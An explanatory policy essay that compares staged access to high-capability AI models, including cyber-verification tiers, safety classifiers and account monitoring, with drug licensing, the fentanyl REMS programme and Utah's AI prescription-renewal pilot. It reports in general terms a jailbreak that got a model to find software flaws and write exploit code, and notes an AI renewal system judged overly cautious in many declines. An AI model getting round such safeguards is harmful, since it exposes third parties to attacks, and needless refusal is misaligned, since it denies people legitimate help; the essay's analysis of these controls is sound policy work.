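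Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the new safeguards on a less risky model first. Unlike the evidence that widens an adaptive licence, the condition for wider release concerned only the safeguards, so a perfect record among the partners would not by itself have brought general release closer.

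In a separate decision, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations on 2 June, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations that maintained code where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and each had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new group added industries that had been scarce in the first, such as power, water, healthcare and communications.

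Anthropic declined to name the newcomers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, the newspaper also listed countries friendly to the United States, including Canada, France, India and Japan. If that list is representative, a partner's nationality mattered as well as its security and importance.

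### One model in two forms

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release would need safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough not to block legitimate work. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built such safeguards yet. One week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public and described the safeguards as robust enough.

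The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had made Fable 5's classifiers strong but not precise. They covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered it and the user was told. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests, but reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the older model.

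Commercial pressure may also have influenced the timing of the release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing reflected greater confidence in the safeguards. Either way, Anthropic both set the condition for general release and decided when it had been met.

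Glasswing partners could upgrade the same day to Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biologists the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones still in place. It could therefore give each group only the dangerous ability its work required. Both models went offline later in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access, and returned after it lifted the order.

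In August, Anthropic let the public version of Fable 5 answer more biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had blocked nearly all biology at launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or understand symptoms, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

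This is the closest thing in the case to a wider indication, because a defined set of uses became available after a test. But the test measured the classifier rather than the model.

### From selection to application

In June, Penn said there was no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic opened it to more of them on 6 October, when it reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. It released the current versions on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two again share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but people and organisations must apply and pass the checks to use Mythos 5.2.

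Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opens its lowest tier, Defense Access, to individuals such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. They must show official photo ID and describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Organisations must also confirm that they protect their accounts properly.

Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or public credit for a recent discovery. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Organisations in this tier must also run background checks. Applicants for Specialized Access must show they have authority to test systems such as power grids, and explain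 what the tier below prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

Within six months, access to Mythos-class models went from about 50 organisations, largely picked by Anthropic itself, to any security professional who could pass a fairly quick check. But the lower tiers keep more of the safeguards, so the newcomers could do less with the model than Glasswing's members could. Anthropic also requires most users in the programme to let it retain data so it can watch for misuse.

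OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February that gave users who verified their identity fewer interruptions and offered more permissive models by invitation only. In April, a week after Glasswing began, the company extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for clear, objective criteria and automated checks because the company doesn't think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Even so, OpenAI reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions and extra abilities, for vetted security firms, organisations and researchers.

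The two programmes now look much alike. OpenAI's, called Daybreak, has two main tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Assessing that ability takes much the same judgement as Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners, and an identity check cannot establish it.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
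| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming suspected flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work, but generally not on the newest models |
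| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's newest specialised cybersecurity model |

### Access for biology

Developers have expanded access to models for biological work more cautiously. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026. Its first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI reserved the model for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security. Only business customers in the United States qualified at launch, The Decoder reported. Academic laboratories at American universities can now also apply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for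 life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier that lets vetted organisations use the company's ordinary models for biological work.

Biologists waited longer than Anthropic's security partners for access to Mythos-class models. In August, Anthropic was still directing professional researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models and had only just enrolled the first participants in a scheme for Mythos-class access. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through their own verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

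### Who bears the risk

A patient who takes a new drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit. The patient can also read the leaflet and refuse the drug. But some drugs can harm people other than the patient. Thalidomide harmed children in the womb, overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, and some patients sell their opioids. Regulators put extra controls on drugs like these, but most licensing decisions concern the people who will take the medicine.

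The main concern with a model that can write exploits is harm to people who don't use it. If someone uses the model to break into a hospital's computers and the hospital has to cancel operations, the patients never agreed to that risk and may never learn that a model was involved. A regulator that weighed benefits and risks only for the model's users would approve it for criminals, because they benefit greatly from using it.

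Outsiders can also gain from early access, and Anthropic chose its June partners largely for that reason. When a partner repairs widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer. This is a little like vaccinating nurses first, partly to protect their patients. But people who depend on the software remain exposed until someone fixes it, and they have no control over how long that takes. Anthropic reported in June that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the slow part, rather than finding them.

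A small first group is also less reassuring when misuse can harm outsiders. If none of 200 organisations misuses a model, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 1.5%, by the same rule that applies to 200 patients without a side effect. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. At 1.5%, 200,000 users would include 3,000 who misuse the model, and one of them might be enough to cause a disaster. The real rate is probably far lower, but later users will also be less carefully chosen than the first 200. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its vetting will not prevent all misuse, and it relies on its other safeguards as well.

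This imbalance is reversed in biology. When Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering biology questions, students and doctors bore the burden of a restriction meant to protect everyone from a biological weapon. Medicine regulators face a milder version of this problem when they restrict antibiotics.

### Who is left out

Patients outside a drug's first indication may suffer from the delay, but they don't compete with the patients inside it. Early access to an AI model can be worth a lot of money, and those without it may lose business to those who have it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were Glasswing launch partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for access, and describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in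 the industry.

Selective access also benefits developers. They can earn money from a model they consider too dangerous for general sale, and restricting access advertises the model's power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners for Mythos Preview and also offered it to participants through their cloud services. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose badly, since these companies run software that much of the world depends on, but Anthropic has customers among those it puts first, whereas a drug regulator does not.

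Small organisations are at a disadvantage even where the rules treat everyone alike. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible, which also depends on money, computing equipment and technical skill. Suppose a security project feeds a model a billion tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge) and gets 100 million back. Once the free credits ran out, this would have cost $37,500 with Mythos Preview, and it would cost $12,000 with Mythos 5.2. That is a small sum for a bank but a large one for a volunteer who maintains open-source software, so Anthropic's donations and credits matter. The stricter tiers also favour firms that already have certificates, managed devices and staff to handle the application.

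Some of those without access to the model still benefit. A small company that runs Linux gets the fixes that Glasswing partners make to Linux, but it gets no such help with software it wrote itself. Products like Claude Security can provide some of that help, though they also bring more business to Anthropic and the security firms that build on its models.

A restriction can also protect the developer from competition. At launch, Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5 less helpful to people building highly capable AI, and did not tell them. After an outcry, it began to treat these requests like those on biology and hacking, so that users are told when the model refuses or a weaker one takes over. The newsletter The Batch, in *Behold Mythos!*, objected that the limit still hampers potential competitors. Anthropic might have a safety reason to slow some of this work, but it also has a commercial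 one, and an outsider cannot easily tell which led to the restriction. Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot in the lower tiers, where applicants can compare their evidence with the list, but they help less at the top, where so much depends on the developer's judgement of who matters most.

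## Controlling use without a prescriber

An AI developer can choose its first users carefully and still have little control over what they do next. With medicines, doctors, pharmacists and payers have most of that control. The licence sets out who should take a drug, and these groups apply it to each patient.

A doctor examines the patient and refuses to prescribe the drug if the patient doesn't have the condition named in the licence. A pharmacist checks the prescription against the patient's other medicines and can refuse to fill it. An insurer or health service can decline to pay. If the patient comes back with side effects, the doctor can stop the treatment and report the problem to the regulator. Any of them can make a mistake, but another may catch it, and a doctor or pharmacist who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise.

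Adaptive licensing depends on these people more than conventional licensing does, because the early evidence covers so few kinds of patient. Eichler and colleagues say it requires a move from "open" to "targeted" utilisation. In open utilisation, doctors are almost free to prescribe off-label and nobody collects evidence from the results. Targeted utilisation means that regulators, payers and drug companies steer the medicine towards the intended patients.

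Regulators have only limited means of steering how a drug is used. They can, for example, require reminders about medical tests or a programme to prevent pregnancy during treatment. Eichler and colleagues think payers and professional societies do more, through audits, higher charges to patients and treatment protocols. Payers mostly want to save money, so they lose interest once cheap generic copies arrive, but by then the early stage should be over. Restricting an approved drug to certain patients should be easiest for diseases that only a few specialist centres treat. It is harder in the United States, where such restrictions conflict with the tradition of leaving medical practice to doctors.

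### How often doctors prescribe off-label

American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug to any patient for any use, as *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* explains. They often have good reasons to prescribe outside the approval. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* mentions children and pregnant women, whom drug trials have usually left out, and patients for whom the approved treatments have failed.

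*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known measurement of off-label prescribing. It used a 2001 national survey to compare the diagnosis behind each use of 160 common drugs with the approved indications. About 150 million uses, or 21%, were off-label. The share was 46% for anticonvulsants and 83% for one of them, gabapentin. The study found little or no scientific support for 73% of off-label use, though such use can rest on good research.

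A newer study suggests that things have not improved. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed about 1.6 million prescriptions that 46,770 Americans received between 2016 and 2021. They counted a prescription as on-label if the patient had any condition for which the drug was approved, even if the doctor had prescribed it for something else. By that standard, 25% were off-label. When they counted only the condition linked to the prescription, the figure rose to about 44%.

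Blankart and Lichtenberg also report that 54% of prescriptions went to someone with a condition that made the drug inadvisable. That figure is probably too high, because it relies on broad disease categories and on what households told interviewers. They themselves cite British research that found contraindicated use in only about 4 of every 1,000 patients on several drugs.

These averages include many old drugs, whereas an adaptive licence is most vulnerable in its first months. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites a finding that off-label use made up as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of a drug's approval. Off-label use can also overtake approved use. The FDA approved tiagabine as an add-on to other drugs for people with partial epilepsy. According to *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use*, off-label uses grew from 20% of the drug's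 total in 1998 to 94% in 2004, and it turned out to cause seizures when patients took it as their only or main treatment.

### The restricted programme for fast-acting fentanyl

For the riskiest drugs, the FDA can require the maker to run a safety programme, called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, rather than rely on doctors' judgement alone. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* counts 63 of these programmes in May 2023. Nearly all could include strong measures such as certifying prescribers, registering patients or requiring a test before the pharmacist hands over the drug.

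One of the strictest programmes for any medicine covered fast-acting fentanyl, an opioid that patients take as a lozenge, tablet or spray. The FDA approved it only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take other opioids around the clock. These patients have built up a tolerance to opioids, without which a single dose can stop a person's breathing. From March 2012, prescribers and pharmacies had to complete training and enrol, patients had to sign an agreement, and distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies.

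*Assessment of the FDA risk evaluation and mitigation strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) examined how well the strategy worked, using 4,877 pages of FDA documents obtained through a freedom of information request, including six of the makers' assessment reports. In the makers' surveys, most respondents knew the rules. After a year, only about 12% of prescribers surveyed wrongly believed that patients without tolerance could have the drug. But fewer than 6% of the prescribers contacted over the years responded, for a payment of $125, and those who did may have been unusually well informed.

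But an analysis of insurance claims in the fourth year found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, had no recent record of receiving enough opioids to make them tolerant. A year later the figure was between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product. About a third of surveyed prescribers also said they prescribed the drug to tolerant patients whose chronic pain was not related to cancer.

The makers were supposed to find and discipline prescribers who broke the rules. They relied on sources such as calls to the programme's helpline, reported no case of a patient without tolerance getting the drug, and removed no one for inappropriate prescribing. Rollman and colleagues found that the FDA was also slow to act. It first asked for the claims analysis more than three years into the programme, and concluded only in December 2017 that the programme was failing. It had also weakened one form after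 complaints from makers and doctors, so that prescribers no longer had to declare that their patient was tolerant, only that they understood what tolerance meant.

The programme did have some effect. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) compared trends before and after the programme began, using 99,601 prescriptions from 2010 to 2014 under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. Prescribing dropped by 26.7% at the start, then began to rise again about a year later. The share of first prescriptions that went to patients without known tolerance, which had averaged 30%, fell by more than a fifth and kept falling. But 72% of all prescriptions were for people with no cancer diagnosis that year, and the programme made no clear difference to that share.

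The two studies differ on how many patients lacked tolerance, partly because they defined it differently. The makers' analysis required a week of sufficient opioids immediately before the prescription, while Fleischman and colleagues accepted a high enough average over any of several periods of up to 90 days. Even by the lower estimate, a large minority of patients lacked tolerance and could have died from the drug, although their doctors had passed a course on how to prescribe it.

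FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024) explains that in December 2020 the agency began requiring prescribers to document tolerance with every outpatient prescription and pharmacies to check for changes each time they dispensed the drug. The makers stopped production in September 2024, though the FDA had not asked them to. Fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drug at that point.

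### Classifiers and the safety margin

With a hosted AI model, classifiers can check every use from the day of release.

In cybersecurity, a classifier has to sort clearly harmless requests from clearly dangerous ones, such as building a chain of exploits. Some requests, such as finding flaws in software, are ambiguous because both defenders and attackers make them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks the dangerous and ambiguous requests, as well as some that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin makes it less likely that a dangerous request gets through by mistake, and someone who tricks the classifier slightly may reach only harmless material. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate honest users.

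As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. On a lenient setting, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. On a stricter setting, it blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50,000. The stricter setting therefore stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. So many harmless requests are blocked for each harmful one stopped because harmful requests are rare, and the ratio gets worse as access widens to people who mostly want help with ordinary work. The stricter setting may still be worthwhile if one of those nine requests could have led to a hospital being shut down.

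Better classifiers can improve this trade-off, as Anthropic's did for biology in August. But some requests can't be sorted by their wording, because a hospital's security team and a criminal gang might ask for flaws in the same program in the same words. A doctor can check a patient's account with an examination or a blood test, but a classifier has only the text of the conversation and perhaps the user's access tier, so it cannot check what the user says about their job or who owns the software.

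AI developers may be unable to verify even simple facts about their users. The government order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Similarly, if a regulator restricted a drug to one blood group, pharmacies with no blood test would have to stop selling it altogether.

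A classifier follows its developer's instructions, and the developer has reasons both to loosen and to tighten it. Too many refusals drive customers away, but a serious attack could ruin the developer's reputation. Outsiders have had some influence. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, tried its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. But the developer still decides how many harmless requests to block.

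### Monitoring, deployers and professional users

Developers also review users' past activity, as Anthropic does for Fable 5. An account's records can reveal a pattern that no single request would, such as a series of innocent-looking questions that together amount to planning an attack. They can't show what the user did with the answers or what the same person asked a rival company's model. This review often comes too late to prevent the first harm.

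The fentanyl programme suggests that developers should search for misuse rather than wait for reports of it. A helpline that relied on reports found nothing, but a search of insurance claims found thousands of patients who should never have had the drug. A developer that relies on complaints could easily miss misuse in the same way. It also has to act on what it finds by suspending accounts, even those of good customers.

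Deployers often know more about the people using a model than its developer does. A hospital knows which of its staff are doctors and which patient a question is about, and a bank has checked its customers' identities. Neither is likely to know much about how the developer trained the model or where the model fails. A deployer answers to the developer through its contract, to its own customers, and to whichever regulator oversees its industry. Its position is similar to that of an enrolled pharmacy, which earns money from each sale but has to refuse some sales.

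Some deployers also have legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. But many products built on general-purpose models don't count as high-risk. For those, the developer's terms may be the only rules about use that the deployer has accepted, and the developer loses revenue if it enforces them by cutting the deployer off.

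Professional users come closest to prescribers. A doctor who consults a model about a patient can examine that patient, notice that the advice doesn't fit and ignore it. Doctors also answer to a licensing body, an employer and the courts. But they can't inspect the model's reasoning as they might a colleague's, and they may check its advice less carefully over time, as the MHRA found.

Security staff know whose systems they are testing and whether they have permission. They answer to an employer or client, and can be prosecuted if they lie about that permission. Professional discipline is weaker than in medicine, because a certifying body can withdraw a tester's certificate but in most countries the tester can keep working without it.

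A security tester with access to Mythos 5.2 also differs from a prescriber because they decide about their own use, not somebody else's. They are more like a doctor who writes their own prescriptions, which medical authorities discourage because nobody independent is there to object. An employer can restore some independence by having a second person approve the riskiest work.

### How access leaks

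Restricted drugs reach people who shouldn't have them when patients share or sell their pills, or when someone steals them. Outsiders can get the use of a restricted AI model in similar ways, when an authorised user passes on its answers or someone else gets into the account.

The more users a programme admits, the more often this is likely to happen. Suppose a programme has 200 organisations with 75 users each, the most that Anthropic's Red Team Access allows, for a total of 15,000 people. If each account had a one in 1,000 chance of falling into the wrong hands in a year (an invented figure), the developer should expect about 15 cases a year, even if every organisation had passed its checks honestly. The developer can close a compromised account at once, which isn't possible with a stolen bottle of pills, but it can't take back the answers already given. If the model's weights are open,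 people can run it without an account, so the developer can't cut off their access.

Leaks can also come through the public version of a model. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and once it is published, anyone with an account may be able to use it. One jailbreak led to the government's order in June. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had only reached into the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if the conclusion is right, the leak gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

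Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The company considers most jailbreaks narrow, meaning they unlock one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, is far more serious, and nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June. But Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

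The company is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The current draft considers how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Such a scale could help a regulator avoid withdrawing permission after every jailbreak, just as drug regulators don't withdraw a medicine whenever a patient gives a pill to a friend.

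### Sale without a prescription

Most people who use AI have no professional between them and the model, so medicines sold without a prescription may be a closer comparison. In American law, a drug needs a prescription if it isn't safe to use without a practitioner's supervision, because of its toxicity, how people take it, or the other measures its use requires. Otherwise, consumers can decide for themselves, but they must be able to tell from the label whether the drug suits them and how to use it.

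For some drugs, a label alone isn't enough, but a doctor may not be necessary. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lets a company sell such a drug without a prescription if buyers first meet an extra condition, such as completing a questionnaire that establishes whether the drug is right for them. FDA officials expect people to do this through an app or other device and then buy from a secure website, according to RAPS's *Convergence FDA officials tout open door policy*. Possible candidates include statins, which lower cholesterol, and drugs for high blood pressure.

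Several details of the rule would suit AI. The company has to submit a separate application for the non-prescription version, even if the FDA has already approved the drug on prescription. It may sell both versions at the same time if only the condition differs, much as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. It must report failures of the condition to the FDA. It can't drop or change the condition on its own, because the FDA treats a drug sold without the approved condition as misbranded. If a regulator permitted a model on the same terms, the developer would have to report classifier failures and could not loosen the classifiers without the regulator's approval.

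Regulators had rejected companies' earlier attempts to sell statins without a prescription because they worried that people would take the drugs when they didn't need them or when they weren't safe, the cardiologist Steven Nissen recalled in Healio's *Web app can help patients determine if they qualify for a statin* (2024). Nissen led a trial of a web app meant to address this concern for the statin rosuvastatin. Cleveland Clinic (2024) reports that 1,196 people used the app and that more than 90% reached the same conclusion as a clinician about whether they should take the drug. Of those who went on to a six-month treatment phase, 98% used it correctly, and their LDL ("bad") cholesterol fell by 35%. American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024) reports that nobody had a serious adverse reaction to the drug and that AstraZeneca, which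 makes rosuvastatin, paid for the study.

A questionnaire can replace much of what a prescriber does, at least for volunteers who want to get the answer right. Up to 10% of them still got it wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for a low dose of a well-understood drug, but not for a model that writes exploits. When the FDA published its consumer guide, *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), it had not approved any drug under the new rule. The political mood favours wider sale, however. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said that most drugs should be available over the counter (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026).

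The comparison works best where the main danger is to the user. Someone who lies to the statin app risks their own health, so most people have good reason to be honest. The same is true of someone who asks a chatbot about symptoms. A few screening questions could direct those with chest pain to a doctor. But someone planning a cyberattack will give the acceptable answers.

Controls on pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that can be made into methamphetamine, offer a better model for that case. Since 2006, American shops have had to keep it behind the counter, check buyers' identification, record each sale and limit how much one person can buy. A shop assistant can't verify why someone wants the drug, so the controls rely on identity and quantity, which the assistant can check. Many states also have pharmacies share their records, so that a buyer can't get round the limit by going to another shop.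 AI developers can likewise verify identities and cap use, but a user suspended by one developer can often open an account with another.

### Checking every use

A hosted model is in one respect easier to control than any medicine, because a classifier can check every request and stop an answer halfway through. A doctor sees a patient for a few minutes, and the patient then takes the pills at home for weeks. Even the stricter fentanyl programme of 2020 checked only prescribing and dispensing.

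Developers can also repair these checks faster than a regulator could retrain thousands of doctors. After approving the fentanyl programme, the FDA took almost nine years to require proof of tolerance with each prescription. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within about two weeks of learning about the Amazon technique, and it applied to every Fable 5 user as soon as the model came back.

The same uniformity makes mistakes more dangerous. Rollman and colleagues found that the fentanyl programme had 8,151 enrolled prescribers in its fifth year. If one was careless or corrupt, the others might still refuse the patient. But a jailbreak that works on a classifier is likely to work for everyone who tries it until the developer finds out. Using several different defences helps, as long as the same trick doesn't defeat them all.

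Checking requests more often doesn't tell a developer who the user is. Even checking the wording of every request won't reveal a stolen account if the thief asks for the same things as its owner. A staged permission would therefore need classifiers to check each request, and deployers, employers or identity checks to verify the person making it.

Someone outside the company would also need to look at the results. For years, the makers of fast-acting fentanyl reported no improper prescribing, and it was discovered because insurers had their own records of what patients were taking. The equivalent records for a hosted model usually belong to its developer and deployers, and nobody else can check them without permission.

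## What evidence can justify wider access

Even if outsiders can inspect a developer's records, someone has to decide what evidence in them would justify admitting more users. Under a staged permission, this decision is a gate between one stage and the next. Before the stage begins, the regulator and the developer have to agree on the question to be answered (such as whether the tool renews prescriptions safely), the measure used to answer it (such as the share of renewals that harm someone), the threshold, and what happens on either side of it.

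If a developer can restart the count of harm-free uses after every failure, it can keep trying until it gets a good result. A tool that harms one user in 100 has about an 8% chance of getting through 250 uses without harming anyone. The developer would therefore need about 12 attempts, on average, to produce a run of 250 harm-free uses without improving the tool. An update can be a good reason to restart the count, but the earlier failures should stay on the record.

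*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes gates of this kind for hospital AI. Developers would first validate each component, then run the system silently on real cases without anyone acting on its output, then test it with clinicians in charge, and finally monitor it in ordinary use. Each step up would require acceptance criteria set in advance, named people responsible, a way to reverse the step, and a record of unresolved risks. Success in the silent phase alone would not justify live use.

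The right threshold depends on the application. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, say clinicians and developers should set the pass mark for each application according to its clinical risk. Some mistakes that would be acceptable in a tool that drafts appointment letters would be unacceptable in one that renews heart medicines.

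### The rule of three

Serious harms are usually rare, so an early stage will often end without any. When a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect, the rule of three estimates an upper limit on its rate as three divided by the number of patients. The rule also works for an AI model, with uses in place of patients. Statisticians derive it as follows.

Let p be the true chance of harm in each use, and assume that the uses are independent. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

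(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Uses without harm | Upper limit on the harm rate | Harms in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 | 12 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But the regulator can't tell this from the clean run, and a popular AI service can quickly reach a billion uses. Whether 1,000 harms in a billion uses is acceptable depends on whether they are trivial, like badly worded emails, or serious, like overdoses.

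By the same arithmetic, if n uses have caused no harm, a next stage of N uses could still cause up to 3 × N/n harms. A tenfold expansion could therefore cause as many as 30, however large the first stage was.

A single harm in n uses raises the upper limit on the harm rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A developer that had planned to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 3,000 harm-free uses would then need about 4,700 uses in total, with no further harm. The gate's rule should specify beforehand whether the developer may keep collecting evidence after a harm or must stop and investigate.

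### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. The state waived some medical practice rules to allow the trial. A patient proves their identity, photographs the label on their medicine and answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other drugs. The system then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

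The pilot gives the system more independence rather than opening it to a wider group of users. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every decision afterwards. In the third phase, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

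Other reports describe a stricter first phase. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to reach 250 renewals in each of the nine classes before it could leave Phase One. The agreement lets the director of the state's AI office amend the plan in writing, which might explain the difference.

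If 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28, and a clean run of 28 leaves an upper limit of almost 11% on the failure rate. With 250 patients in each class, a clean run lowers that limit to 1.2% per class. Separate counts make sense because the list of 191 drugs includes both vitamin C and apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and safe renewals of vitamin C are not evidence that apixaban renewals are safe.

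Even 250 clean renewals in a class would be weak evidence. If the system harmed one patient in 1,000, it would still have a 78% chance of a clean run. The first phase measures how often doctors agree with the system. It can't measure harm from unsupervised renewals, because a doctor can stop a bad one before the patient gets the drug.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

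The 97% figure is generous because a renewal counts as a mistake only if two doctors object. If each doctor independently spotted 80% of the system's mistakes, both would object to only 64% of them. But doctors often disagree, and a request for more information isn't proof of a mistake. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other.

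The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they might miss the same problems. Patients taking levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, need blood tests to use it safely. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine noted that nothing public shows the system can see laboratory results. If a patient wrongly says their last test was normal, the system and both doctors may approve the renewal.

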